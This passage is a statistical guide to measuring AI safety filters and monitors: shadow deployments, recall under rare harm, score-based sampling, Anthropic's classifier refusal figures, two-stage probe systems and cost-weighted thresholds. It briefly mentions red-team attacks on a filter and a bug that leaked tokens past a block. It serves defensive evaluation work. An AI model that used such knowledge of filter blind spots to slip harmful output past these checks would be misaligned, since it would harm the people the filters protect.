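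A developer could put test results into the formula, but a test set usually produces too few false positives to estimate precision accurately, as with TWGuard's single error. Nobody knows the exact prevalence either.

### Running the filter silently

It is more reliable to let the filter judge live traffic and then check its decisions. In a *silent run*, which engineers usually call a shadow deployment, the filter scores every output and records whether it would have blocked it, but users receive the output unchanged. The procedure has five steps:

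1. Run the filter silently, and store each output with its score and the filter's decision.
2. Label a random sample of the flagged outputs. The harmful share is the precision.
3. Label a separate random sample of the unflagged outputs to look for misses.
4. Multiply the harmful share of each sample by the number of outputs in the group it came from. This gives the harmful outputs that the filter caught and the ones it missed, and so its recall.
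5. Calculate an interval for each estimate.

Say that the filter flags 5,000 of 10 million outputs. Annotators label 400 of the flagged outputs and find that 64 are harmful, so precision is about 16%, and about 800 of the 5,000 flags are correct. The usual approximate 95% interval for a share p in a sample of n is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

which gives 12% to 20% here, or 620 to 980 correct flags. That is good enough for most decisions, and it took only 400 labels.

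The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Suppose the annotators also label 3,000 of the 9,995,000 unflagged outputs and find one harmful. Each labelled output from the flagged group stands for 12.5 outputs, and each one from the unflagged group stands for about 3,300. With those weights, the filter caught an estimated 800 harmful outputs and missed about 3,300, so its recall is about 19%. Calculating recall from the unweighted labels, with 64 of the 65 harmful outputs caught, would wrongly give 98%.

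The interval formula also assumes that the labelled outputs are independent. On live traffic, one user who keeps resending the same prompt can produce hundreds of flags. If the 400 labelled flags come from only 60 users, the correct interval may be much wider than the one the formula gives. Evaluators can allow for this by calculating the interval from resampled users rather than resampled outputs, keeping each user's outputs together.

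For filters that act on the prompt, a silent run also produces the replies that a block would have prevented, so evaluators don't have to generate them separately.

The drawback is that harmful outputs reach users during the run. A developer can reduce this risk by leaving an older filter on, but the new filter should then also score the outputs the old one blocks. Otherwise, the harmful outputs that are easiest to detect never reach the new filter, and its measured precision will be too low.

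Silent runs also can't show how people react to a block. Some users will reword a harmless request and send it again, which may produce a second flag, and others will leave. A silent run doesn't test whether the block works, either. When Anthropic invited people to attack one of its early filters, a software error let them receive up to 128 more tokens of a reply after the filter had flagged it.

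### How many misses a clean sample allows

Now suppose that the annotators find no harm at all in the 3,000 unflagged outputs. If a share p of the unflagged outputs is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is a one-sided limit, and a two-sided interval would go up to 3.7 ÷ n. For 3,000 outputs, the limit is 0.1%, which would mean about 10,000 misses among 9,995,000 outputs. Since the filter caught about 800 harmful outputs, its recall could be anywhere from 7% (800 ÷ 10,800) to 100%.

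Labeling more outputs raises the recall that can be demonstrated only slowly. To show that recall is at least 50%, the annotators would have to read about 37,500 unflagged outputs without finding a harmful one. To show 90%, they would have to read about 337,000. Even a filter with a true recall of 95% would usually fail this second test, because a sample of 337,000 would contain at least one miss about three times in four, and the sample would then no longer show 90% recall.

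The trouble is that most of the labels go to outputs that have no bearing on recall. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of randomly chosen outputs needed to estimate recall is proportional to

R × (1 − R) ÷ (w² × ε)

where R is the recall, w is the standard error the evaluator will accept, and ε is the prevalence. Treating this as an equality, an evaluator who wants to measure a recall of 80% with a standard error of 5 points needs 128 labels if half of the outputs are harmful and 640,000 if 1 in 10,000 is. Both samples contain about 64 harmful outputs, and those 64 determine how accurate the estimate is. The formula for accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, has no ε in it, so a modest random sample is enough to measure accuracy. Unfortunately, accuracy is of little use here, because a filter that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate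 when 1 output in 10,000 is harmful.

When misses are this rare, the result can depend on a single label. In the earlier example with one harmful output among 3,000, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 4% to 90%. The label on that output might be wrong, so a second reader should check every miss found in a sample.

### Sampling by classifier score

An output that scored just below a filter's threshold is much more likely to be harmful than one that scored near zero. Evaluators looking for missed harm can therefore label a larger share of the outputs near the threshold and give each one less weight in the estimate. In this made-up example, the filter flags every output that scores above 0.9, and annotators label 1,000 outputs from each of three lower score bands. The last column gives one-sided 95% limits.

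| Score | Unflagged outputs | Harmful in 1,000 labelled | Estimated misses | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 20,000 | 10 | 200 | 340 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 175,000 | 1 | 175 | 830 |
| Below 0.1 | 9,800,000 | 0 | 0 | 29,000 |

The annotators found 11 misses with 3,000 labels. If the table's estimate of 375 total misses is right, a simple random sample of the same size would have had only about a one-in-nine chance of containing any. The developer now has real misses to study and an estimated recall of 800 ÷ 1,175, or 68%.

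But the upper limit on misses has gotten worse. The lowest band holds 98% of the unflagged outputs but received only a third of the labels, so it could contain up to 29,000 misses. If one of its 1,000 labelled outputs had been harmful, it would have represented about 9,800 outputs, and the estimated recall would have dropped from 68% to 7%. Score-based sampling works well when the filter's misses have scores near the threshold, but badly when the filter gives harmful outputs very low scores, as some guard models do.

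For this reason, Marchant and Rubinstein require every output that could affect the result to have some chance of selection. Skipping the lowest band would reduce the number of labels by a third, but the estimate would leave out any misses in that band, however many labels the evaluator collected in the other two.

Their own method, *adaptive importance sampling*, works in rounds. The program first chooses outputs according to the classifier's scores. After people label a batch, it updates its estimate of where the harmful outputs are and uses that to choose the next batch. Each labelled output gets the weight

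weight = chance of selection in a simple random sample ÷ chance of selection actually used

so the extra attention to high scorers doesn't distort the result.

Marchant and Rubinstein tested this on seven datasets, using known labels in place of human annotators. One dataset, about matching products between two shops, had 1,075 non-matches for every match. There, simple random sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the methods that favoured likely matches. With 5,000 labels, precision-recall curves from random samples varied so much that the researchers call them essentially useless. On a dataset of tweets with about equal numbers in each class, random sampling was competitive. Only the credit card fraud dataset involved people with a reason to avoid detection, so on the other six the scores were probably a better guide to the misses than they would be for a safety filter.

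Dividing outputs into score bands helps little if the evaluator samples each band in proportion to its size. On the product data, this did about as badly as simple random sampling because nearly all the labels still went to low-scoring outputs. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) instead took 60 texts from each of ten bands and weighted the results. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. The spread of the precision estimates fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) also uses a classifier's scores to choose which examples of rare categories to label.

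Evaluators can look for confident misses by labelling outputs that a second signal, such as another company's guard model, scores highly but the filter doesn't. This can find some misses but can't rule out others, because the filter and the second signal may overlook the same outputs.

### Appeals and complaints

A company may also collect appeals from users whose requests its filter blocked. Appeals take no effort to sample, but they don't show how often the filter is wrong. In a made-up case, a filter blocks 5,000 requests, of which 800 are harmful. If 5% of the wrongly blocked users appeal and 1% of the others do, the company receives 210 justified appeals and 8 unjustified ones. Reviewers would uphold 96% of the appeals, although only 84% of the blocks were wrong. If people who want harmful information appealed at a higher rate than wrongly blocked users, the share of appeals upheld would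 instead be lower than the share of blocks that were wrong.

Weighting can't correct this as it does for score-based samples, because nobody knows each user's chance of appealing. That chance also changes with the product. If a redesign hides the appeal button, complaints will fall and the filter will look better. Complaints may also fall because the users the filter annoyed most have left.

Appeals are even less useful for finding misses. Someone who obtains dangerous instructions has no reason to report the filter's failure, so these misses may have no chance of appearing in the sample. Third parties sometimes report harm, for example when a victim finds a threatening message that a chatbot wrote. Such reports prove that the filter missed something, but the number of reports is weak evidence of how many other cases there were.

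Appeals are still worth reading for the kinds of mistakes they reveal. If several pharmacists complain about the same sort of block, the evaluator can take a random sample of blocked pharmacy questions and measure precision on that sample.

### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic has published two sets of measurements of how often its filters intervene in real use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies, either of which can block an exchange. The company wrote lists of permitted and forbidden topics, which it calls a constitution, and trained the classifiers on examples that language models generated from those lists. The researchers chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within set limits on two public collections of prompts.

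In a test on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, a version of the classifiers aimed at chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. If all 19 are extra refusals, the 95% interval for the increase is 0.23 to 0.59 points, so the true increase could easily be 50% larger than the measured one.

Anthropic's blog post announcing the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), calls the increase not statistically significant. This probably comes from comparing the two refusal rates as if they belonged to separate groups of conversations. If the model alone refused 1% of conversations, for example, that comparison would give an interval for the increase of about −0.05 to 0.8 points, which includes zero. But the classifiers can only add refusals. If they judged the same replies that the model gave without them, they caused all 19 extra refusals, and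 chance can't explain the increase. The lack of significance in this test therefore isn't evidence that there was no increase, though an increase of 0.38 points may well be acceptable.

Block rates also vary widely between users, which the average doesn't show. On 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from a public collection, the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, beyond those the model had already refused. This was about nine times the increase on general traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

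Policy and thresholds also matter. An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by paid testers but refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version with the same constitution refused about 1.74%. The 3,000-hour result and the 0.38-point increase therefore describe different filters, and Sharma and colleagues tested the one that refused less only with automated attacks.

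The successor appeared in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successor flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a silent run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The same paper gives 0.073% for Anthropic's own version of the earlier design, about a fifth of the 0.38 points in the first paper.

| Figure | System | What it counts | Where it comes from |
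|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 points | 2025 classifiers, chemical weapons only | extra refusals among conversations | test on 5,000 sampled conversations |
| 0.073% | later version of the 2025 design | refused queries | first week of live use |
| 0.050% | 2026 system | queries it would have refused | silent run of one month |

The counting unit might explain much of the gap between the first two figures. If 0.073% of queries set off a filter at random, about 0.36% of five-query conversations would contain a flag. The filters, thresholds and users may also have differed, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

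The second and third figures both count queries, but one comes from live use and the other from a silent run. People who saw a refusal in the live week could reword their request and trigger another refusal. In the silent run, conversations continued after a flag, so later messages could trigger the filter again. These effects bias the comparison in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown. The 0.05% should have very little sampling error because it covers a month of traffic, but December may not be typical. For instance, fewer students may be asking about chemistry homework.

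Anthropic's blog post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims an 87% drop in refusals, which matches a fall from 0.38 to 0.05. Measured from 0.073%, the drop to 0.05% is only 32%. The second comparison is probably fairer because both figures are shares of production queries. Two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one, 0.038% and 0.036%, but they were less resistant to attack and more expensive to run.

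### Flag rates and false positive rates

The same post describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". That would be a false positive rate, but the paper's figure is a flag rate, which divides all the flags, right and wrong, by all the traffic:

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

A flag rate isn't precision either, because very different filters can have the same one. All three filters in this table flag 5,000 of 10 million outputs, or 0.05%:

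| Harmful outputs | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 19% | 95% | 0.041% |
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 90% | 45% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1% | 5% | 0.050% |

The post's wording probably makes the filter look slightly worse than it is. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate, and it is lower if some of the flags are correct. But using the 0.05% flag rate as the false positive rate in the precision formula could give a misleading answer. If 4 in 10,000 queries were harmful and the filter caught 95% of them, its precision would be 76%, but the formula would give 43%.

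A filter can't have more correct flags than there are harmful outputs, so its precision can't exceed the prevalence of harmful outputs divided by the flag rate. For example, if 1 output in 10,000 is harmful and the filter flags 0.05% of outputs, its precision is at most 20%. To measure the actual precision, someone has to label a sample of the flagged outputs.

A developer also can't infer changes in harm directly from the flag rate. For the filter at the start of this section, doubling the prevalence from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would raise the flag rate by only 16%, because most of its flags are false positives. A small rise in the number of harmless questions about chemistry could have the same effect.

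### How errors combine in a two-stage filter

The 2026 system works in two stages to save computing power. An activation probe checks every exchange with almost no extra computation. In the silent run, it passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the prompt and the reply together. For every 10 million queries, about 550,000 reached the second stage, and about 5,000 of those (1 in 110) were flagged. Many false positives from the probe are acceptable because the second stage clears most of them without users noticing.

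The second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the first stage misses, because it never receives them. If the first stage sends 98% of harmful exchanges to the second, and the second catches 97% of those, the whole system catches 0.98 × 0.97, or 95%. The false positive rates multiply in the same way. If the first stage sends on 5.5% of harmless exchanges and the second flags 0.9% of those, the whole system flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges.

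The second figure in each product must be measured on the exchanges that the first stage passed on. Those exchanges include the hard negatives, so the second stage will make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic. An evaluator who tested the two stages separately on ordinary traffic and multiplied the results would underestimate the number of false positives.

The next table shows how much the results depend on whether two classifiers make the same mistakes. Alone, each classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

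| | Recall, independent errors | Recall, same errors | False positive rate, independent errors | False positive rate, same errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | 81% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Either can flag | 99% | 90% | 1.99% | 1% |

The 2025 system belongs in the bottom row, because either of its classifiers could block an exchange. The 2026 system is closer to the top row but doesn't quite fit. Once the probe sends an exchange to the classifier, the system takes a weighted average of their scores, 55% probe and 45% classifier, so a high score from one can make up for a doubtful score from the other. This works best if their errors differ. On attempts to break the system, the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's scores less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers matched each other.

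A two-stage system also makes it easier to look for misses, because it divides the traffic into three groups: flagged exchanges, exchanges that the second stage cleared, and exchanges that never reached the second stage. The second group is small and contains the most suspicious of the unflagged exchanges, so it is a good place to use human labels.

For the third group, the developer can send a random 1% to the second stage anyway and have people check whatever it flags. In the example, that is about 94,500 exchanges, which would raise the second stage's workload from 5.5% to 6.4% of traffic. If the second stage caught no harmful exchanges in this sample, the rule of three would put the number it would catch in the whole group at no more than about 300. The 3,000 human labels in the earlier example gave a limit of about 10,000 misses. But the limit of 300 covers only misses that the second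 stage would catch, and people can find harmful exchanges that get past both stages only by reading unflagged traffic.

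## Weighing errors that cause unequal harm

A false alarm and a miss rarely do the same amount of harm. Blocking a harmless chemistry question wastes a student's time, while answering a harmful one could help someone make a poison. A developer therefore can't set a filter's threshold from its error rates alone, because someone also has to decide how bad each kind of error is.

### When to intervene

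Let *a* be the cost of a false alarm, *m* the cost of a miss and *p* the probability that an output is harmful. Blocking the output has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, because the block is a mistake only if the output is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × m. Blocking is cheaper when p × m is larger than (1 − p) × a, which rearranges to

p > a ÷ (a + m)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for blocking an output is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. The filter should then block an output that has a 2% chance of being harmful, even though 98 out of 100 such blocks will be mistakes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general theory and the example of a bank reasonably refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for doctors deciding whether to treat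 a patient.

The quantity *a* is how much worse it is to block a harmless output than to deliver it, and *m* is how much worse it is to deliver a harmful output than to block it. Elkan advises measuring everything from one fixed baseline, because it is easy to count the same loss twice. If a useful answer is worth 1 to the user and no answer is worth 0, then *a* is 1. A developer who instead scores the block as −1, because the user "lost" an answer, makes *a* equal to 2 and nearly doubles the threshold.

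The rule also needs a real probability, which a classifier's score often isn't. As noted earlier, a score of 0.9 from LLaDA-Guard means a probability of only about 0.9% when 1 text in 1,000 is harmful. With a threshold of 1%, the filter should therefore block texts that score about 0.91 or higher. If 1 text in 100 were harmful, it should block those that score 0.5 or higher. Elkan gives a formula for this conversion, which works if the proportion of harmful texts has changed but harmful and harmless texts each look the same as before. He recommends training a classifier on the data as they are and weighing the harm of each kind of error afterwards, since changing the mix of training examples has little effect on the classifiers that many learning methods produce.

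### Break-even precision

The same reasoning applies to corrections. If a good change gains *g* and a bad change loses *l*, a correction step breaks even when precision × g equals (1 − precision) × l. So

break-even precision = l ÷ (g + l)

Precision here is the share of good changes among all changes that help or harm, so neutral changes don't count. If a bad change does four times as much harm as a good change does good, precision must be at least 80% for the benefits to offset the harm.

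The correction step in the earlier example made 280 changes for the better and 80 for the worse, so it breaks even if a bad change does 280 ÷ 80 = 3.5 times as much harm as a good change does good. If a bad change does three times as much, the step's net benefit equals 40 good changes, and if it does four times as much, the net harm is the same size. The 95% interval for the break-even ratio is about 2.8 to 4.6 if the 360 changes are a random sample of what the step does. An evaluator who thinks a bad change matters four times as much as a good one therefore can't yet tell whether to keep the step.

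For the four rules behind those changes, this ratio is 40 for repairing JSON, 9.5 for masking phone numbers, 4 for masking passwords and 0.27 for the block list. The block list would be worth keeping only if each bad change did at most about a quarter as much harm as each good change did good. The password rule's ratio is less than half the phone rule's, but its mistakes do so little damage that it might still be the better rule. Each rule therefore needs its own estimate of the harm a bad change does and the good a correct one does.

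For a blocking filter, break-even precision and the threshold both equal a ÷ (a + m), but confusing them can lead to a bad setting. Break-even precision applies to the average flag, and a developer can use it to check whether the filter is better than no filter. The threshold applies to each output separately, including the least suspicious one that the filter blocks.

The next table shows the difference for the three thresholds from the earlier made-up classifier, using a million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. The last three columns give the total harm from errors, counting one false alarm as 1.

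| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts as 10 | Cost if it counts as 100 | Cost if it counts as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 999 | **4,999** | 40,999 | 400,999 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 9,990 | 11,490 | **24,990** | 159,990 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 79,920 | 80,420 | 84,920 | **129,920** |
| Block everything | 0 | 999,000 | 999,000 | 999,000 | 999,000 |

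If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, break-even precision is about 1%. At a threshold of 0.50, the filter has a precision of 1.2%, so using it results in less total harm than having no filter. But a threshold of 0.80 would cut that harm by more than two thirds. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 catches 100 more harmful outputs but causes 69,930 more false alarms, so only 0.14% of the extra flags are correct. The overall precision hides this because it also counts the flags the filter would have made at 0.80, which are more often correct.

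### What common measures assume about costs

Any measure used to rank filters gives some weight to each kind of error, even if the person using it hasn't considered how much harm each kind causes. This table shows which setting of the same classifier ranks highest under each measure, and how many false alarms count as much as one miss.

| Measure | Setting chosen | One miss equals |
|---|---|---|
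| Accuracy on live traffic | no filter | 1 false alarm |
| F1 on live traffic | 0.95 | about 3 |
| F1 on the balanced test set | 0.50 | about 1,100 |
| Net benefit at a 1% threshold | 0.80 | 99 |
| Highest recall with at most 1% false positives | 0.80 | anything from 36 to 699 |

*Expected cost*, the measure used in the previous table, multiplies each error by its cost and adds up the results, so its weights are visible. Accuracy is the special case in which both kinds of error have the same cost. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that judging sentencing decisions by accuracy would count wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers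 at two of the conferences.

The weights in the F-beta score are harder to see because they change with the score. *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) shows that maximising F-beta is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of errors, where each miss has weight 1 + β² − F, each false alarm has weight F, and F is the best score the classifier can reach. If the best F1 is 0.9, a miss counts about 1.2 times as much as a false alarm. If the best F1 is 0.1, it counts 19 times as much. Two teams that both report F1 can therefore be using very different weights, and a team's weights will change as its classifier improves.

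Putting those costs into the rule for when to intervene gives a threshold of F ÷ (1 + β²), which is half of F at β = 1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, reach the same result for calibrated classifiers. They also show that a classifier with no information gets its best F1 by flagging everything, which they note is undesirable when the target is rare. A filter that blocked every output would be useless, but it would get a higher F1 than a filter that never blocked anything.

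The grammar contest's organisers chose β = 0.5 to penalise wrong corrections more than missed errors, but at the winner's score of 0.373, a missed error counted for (1.25 − 0.373) ÷ 0.373, or about 2.4 wrong corrections. An extra edit would have raised the winner's score if it had a better than 30% chance of being right. With β = 0.5, wrong corrections count for more than missed errors only above a score of 0.625, which no system in that contest came near. The choice did make wrong corrections count for more than they would have at β = 1, but still for less than missed errors, contrary to the organisers' aim.

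In the table above, choosing the setting with the highest F1 never gives 0.80, which is the best setting when a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms. A developer could find a β that gives the right setting, but would need to know how much harm each type of error does, and could then calculate the expected harm directly.

**Net benefit.** Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure for medical tests that starts from the threshold. They ask how likely a disease would have to be before a patient would choose treatment, and take the relative harm of the two errors from the answer. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, so the doctor treats a missed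 cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At a threshold *t*, the measure is

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

where n is the number of patients. The result is in units of true positives. With a 1% threshold, the filter set at 0.80 has a net benefit of 850 − 9,990 ÷ 99, or 749 per million outputs. It is therefore as useful as a filter that catches 749 harmful outputs without any false alarms. Having no filter scores 0, and blocking everything scores about −9,100. For any one pair of costs, net benefit and expected cost always rank filters in the same order. Net benefit is easier to explain to people who would find "24,990 units of cost" meaningless.

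Vickers and colleagues insist on comparing every test with treating everyone and treating no one, since a test that does worse than either isn't worth using. They also subtract a fixed amount from the net benefit to account for the burden of the test itself. A developer can do the same for a filter's computing costs and delay. If it would be worth running a perfect filter on at most 100,000 outputs to catch one harmful one, the deduction is 1 per 100,000, or 10 per million, which lowers the net benefit from 749 to 739 per million.

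**Cost curves.** Often neither the costs nor the prevalence of harm is known exactly. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, combine the two into one number, which they put on the horizontal axis of a graph:

x = (prevalence × m) ÷ (prevalence × m + (1 − prevalence) × a)

normalised cost = x × miss rate + (1 − x) × false positive rate

Each setting of a classifier is then a straight line that starts at its false positive rate on the left and ends at its miss rate on the right. At any x, the lowest line marks the setting with the lowest normalised cost. With a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, x is 0.09 and the filter set at 0.80 has a normalised cost of 0.023. If harm were ten times rarer but each miss ten times worse, x would hardly change, so the best setting would stay the same.

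The graph also includes lines for flagging nothing and flagging everything, which show where a classifier does worse than one or both. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the 0.80 setting beats both as long as a miss does as much harm as between about 12 and 6,600 false alarms. When Drummond and Holte repeated part of a published comparison on sonar data, they found that at two of its four cost ratios, 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, giving every example the same label would have done better than using the classifiers. The graph's main limitation is that normalised costs are relative, so it can't show whether the total harm is large or small.

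**A fixed limit on one error.** Many developers choose the threshold that catches the most harm while keeping false positives below a limit, as Anthropic did with its first published classifiers. Such a limit treats false alarms as free up to the limit and as unacceptable beyond it. It still implies a range of costs, which an evaluator can find by comparing neighbouring settings. Drummond and Holte give the condition under which two settings cost the same:

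difference in recall ÷ difference in false positive rate = ((1 − prevalence) × a) ÷ (prevalence × m)

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 raises recall by 25 points and the false positive rate by 0.9 points. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the two settings do equal harm if one miss is as harmful as 36 false alarms. For 0.80 and 0.50, the break-even figure is 699. A 1% limit on the false positive rate, which selects 0.80, therefore makes sense only for someone who considers a miss between 36 and 699 times as harmful as a false alarm. If harm were ten times rarer, those figures would rise to about 360 and 7,000, but the limit would still select the same threshold. A developer who uses a fixed limit should therefore recheck it whenever the prevalence estimate changes.

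### The weights in Google DeepMind's probe paper

Kramár and colleagues combine their nine error rates into one score, giving a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false positives on hard negatives. They explain that they almost never want to flag ordinary prompts but can accept an occasional flag on a harmless security question.

It would be natural to read these numbers as meaning that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed attack. But the weights apply to rates, and the two rates have different denominators. One percentage point of false positives on a million prompts is about 10,000 false alarms, while one percentage point of misses is only 10 missed attacks if 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack. To find what the weights imply about single errors, we divide each weight by the share of traffic that its rate covers:

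cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm = (5 ÷ prevalence) ÷ (50 ÷ (1 − prevalence))

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, this is 5,000 ÷ 50.05, so one miss counts as much as about 100 false alarms. At 1 in 10,000, it counts as much as about 1,000. Calculating the paper's score doesn't require a prevalence, but without one nobody can tell whether the weights are reasonable.

The weight for hard negatives is 25 times smaller than the weight for ordinary traffic, but hard negatives are probably also much rarer. If they make up 1% of prompts, a single false alarm on a hard negative counts about four times as much as one on an ordinary prompt. It would count less only if hard negatives made up more than about 4% of prompts. Whether this result fits the researchers' stated reason for the low weight depends on how many security professionals use the product.

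The weight of 2 for hard negatives also had no effect on the researchers' choice of thresholds. They chose each threshold on validation data that contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so only the weights of 50 and 5 mattered. They used the hard-negative weight later, when they compared the finished classifiers on the test sets.

An earlier version of the work gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, which makes a miss worth about 20 false alarms at the same prevalence. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight because the thresholds set with the lower one missed far too many attacks, and they published both sets of results. The scores in the two columns below use different weights, so only the ranks are comparable.

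| Classifier | Score and rank, misses weighted 5 | Score and rank, misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04%, 1st of 16 | 1.32%, 8th of 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21%, 2nd | 0.94%, 4th |
| Selected probe | 2.64%, 6th | 0.88%, 2nd |
| 20-head version of the selected probe | 2.74%, 7th | 0.87%, 1st |
| Attention probe | 3.53%, 9th | 0.94%, 3rd |

Gemini 2.5 Flash makes the same errors in both columns because it answers yes or no and has no threshold to adjust. The probes' thresholds were made stricter or looser to suit the weights. With the lower weight on misses, the attention probe comes third even though it misses 92% of long attacks. Many of these differences are too small to mean much, but a fall from first to eighth is large. Anyone choosing between a prompted model and a probe should first decide which set of weights is closer to their own.

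(The published scores also involve some further step. Applying the weights of 50, 5 and 2 directly to Gemini 2.5 Flash's nine published error rates gives about 3.1%, not 2.04%.)

The researchers used Google's AlphaEvolve to search for new probe designs and scored each design by the largest of several weighted error rates. False positives had a weight of 200 on ordinary traffic, 40 on long inputs and 6.7 on security prompts, while missed attacks had a weight of 4. The weighted rates are equal when the error rates are 0.5%, 2.5%, 15% and 25%, respectively. Lowering any rate other than the one with the largest weighted value doesn't improve the score, so the scoring works more like a set of targets than a weighted sum.

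### Estimating the two costs

A single *m* for all misses is rarely realistic. A filter may have to look for both insults and instructions that could kill people, and missing the instructions is far worse. The rule can be extended by multiplying the probability of each kind of harm by its severity and adding the results. Suppose one reply has a 20% chance of being mildly insulting, which is as bad as two false alarms, and another has a 0.1% chance of containing instructions as bad as 10,000 false alarms. The expected harm of delivering the reply is 0.4 for the first and 10 for the second. The expected harm of blocking it by mistake is 0.8 for the first and about 1 for the second. The filter should therefore deliver the first reply and block the second, even though the first is more likely to be harmful.

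Elkan's card payment example shows the same thing with money. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs the bank $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of its value if it is legitimate and loses all of it if it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above 2%. A filter can likewise have a separate threshold for each category of harm. A single F-score over all categories would give every miss the same weight.

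**Irreversible harm.** Someone whose question is wrongly blocked can often reword it or appeal, and may lose only a few minutes. Nobody can take back a dangerous recipe once it has gone out. This is a good reason to make *m* large compared with *a*, but it doesn't always apply. A person in a crisis who gets a canned refusal may not try again. A correction that overwrites the only copy of a text also does permanent damage. Keeping the original makes that error much less harmful.

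**Rare catastrophes.** The rule stops being useful when *m* is enormous and *p* is tiny. If a miss were as bad as 100 million false alarms, the threshold would be 1 in 100 million. No classifier gives reliable probabilities that small. By the rule of three, annotators would have to read 300 million outputs from a category without finding harm to be confident that its average risk was below the threshold. The decision would depend on the product of two guesses, either of which could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Drummond and Holte have good reason to assume that all costs are finite, because an infinite cost for misses would require blocking everything.

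In such cases, it makes more sense to decide which topics the filter should cover and how much effort an attacker should need to get past it. Anthropic made the first kind of decision when it deliberately blocked nearly all biology queries at one launch. False alarms still matter because the harm they cause limits how broad the filter's coverage can reasonably be.

In the prostate example, the patient bears both errors, so it makes sense to ask what the patient would prefer. With a filter, a false alarm affects the user who asked a harmless question, while a miss may injure someone who has never used the product. Neither person can fairly decide alone how to weigh the two errors. The company has its own losses, such as cancelled subscriptions and bad publicity, and these may differ a lot from the harm to other people. An evaluation should therefore state whose losses it includes.

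A sum also doesn't show how the errors are spread across people. A thousand false alarms add the same amount to the total whether they affect a thousand people or only ten toxicologists, but the ten toxicologists can no longer do their work with the product. One way to account for this is to give more weight to each further false alarm for the same person. A simpler way is to report the false positive rate for each affected group and set a limit on it.

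**The value of a blocked answer.** The value of a correct flag is the harm that the block prevents. In the medical study described earlier, Llama Guard blocked about 17 unsafe replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it also blocked more than 1,000 good ones. Using the filter was worthwhile only if an unsafe reply was at least 60 times as bad as losing a good one.

A block may also prevent only part of the harm because people can find the same information elsewhere. Vickers and colleagues give a medical example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, and the two harms are equally bad, a patient's heart attack risk must be at least 10% to justify taking it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, 5% is enough. Similarly, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm but a block prevents only a tenth of that harm, the threshold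 for blocking rises from 1% to about 9%.

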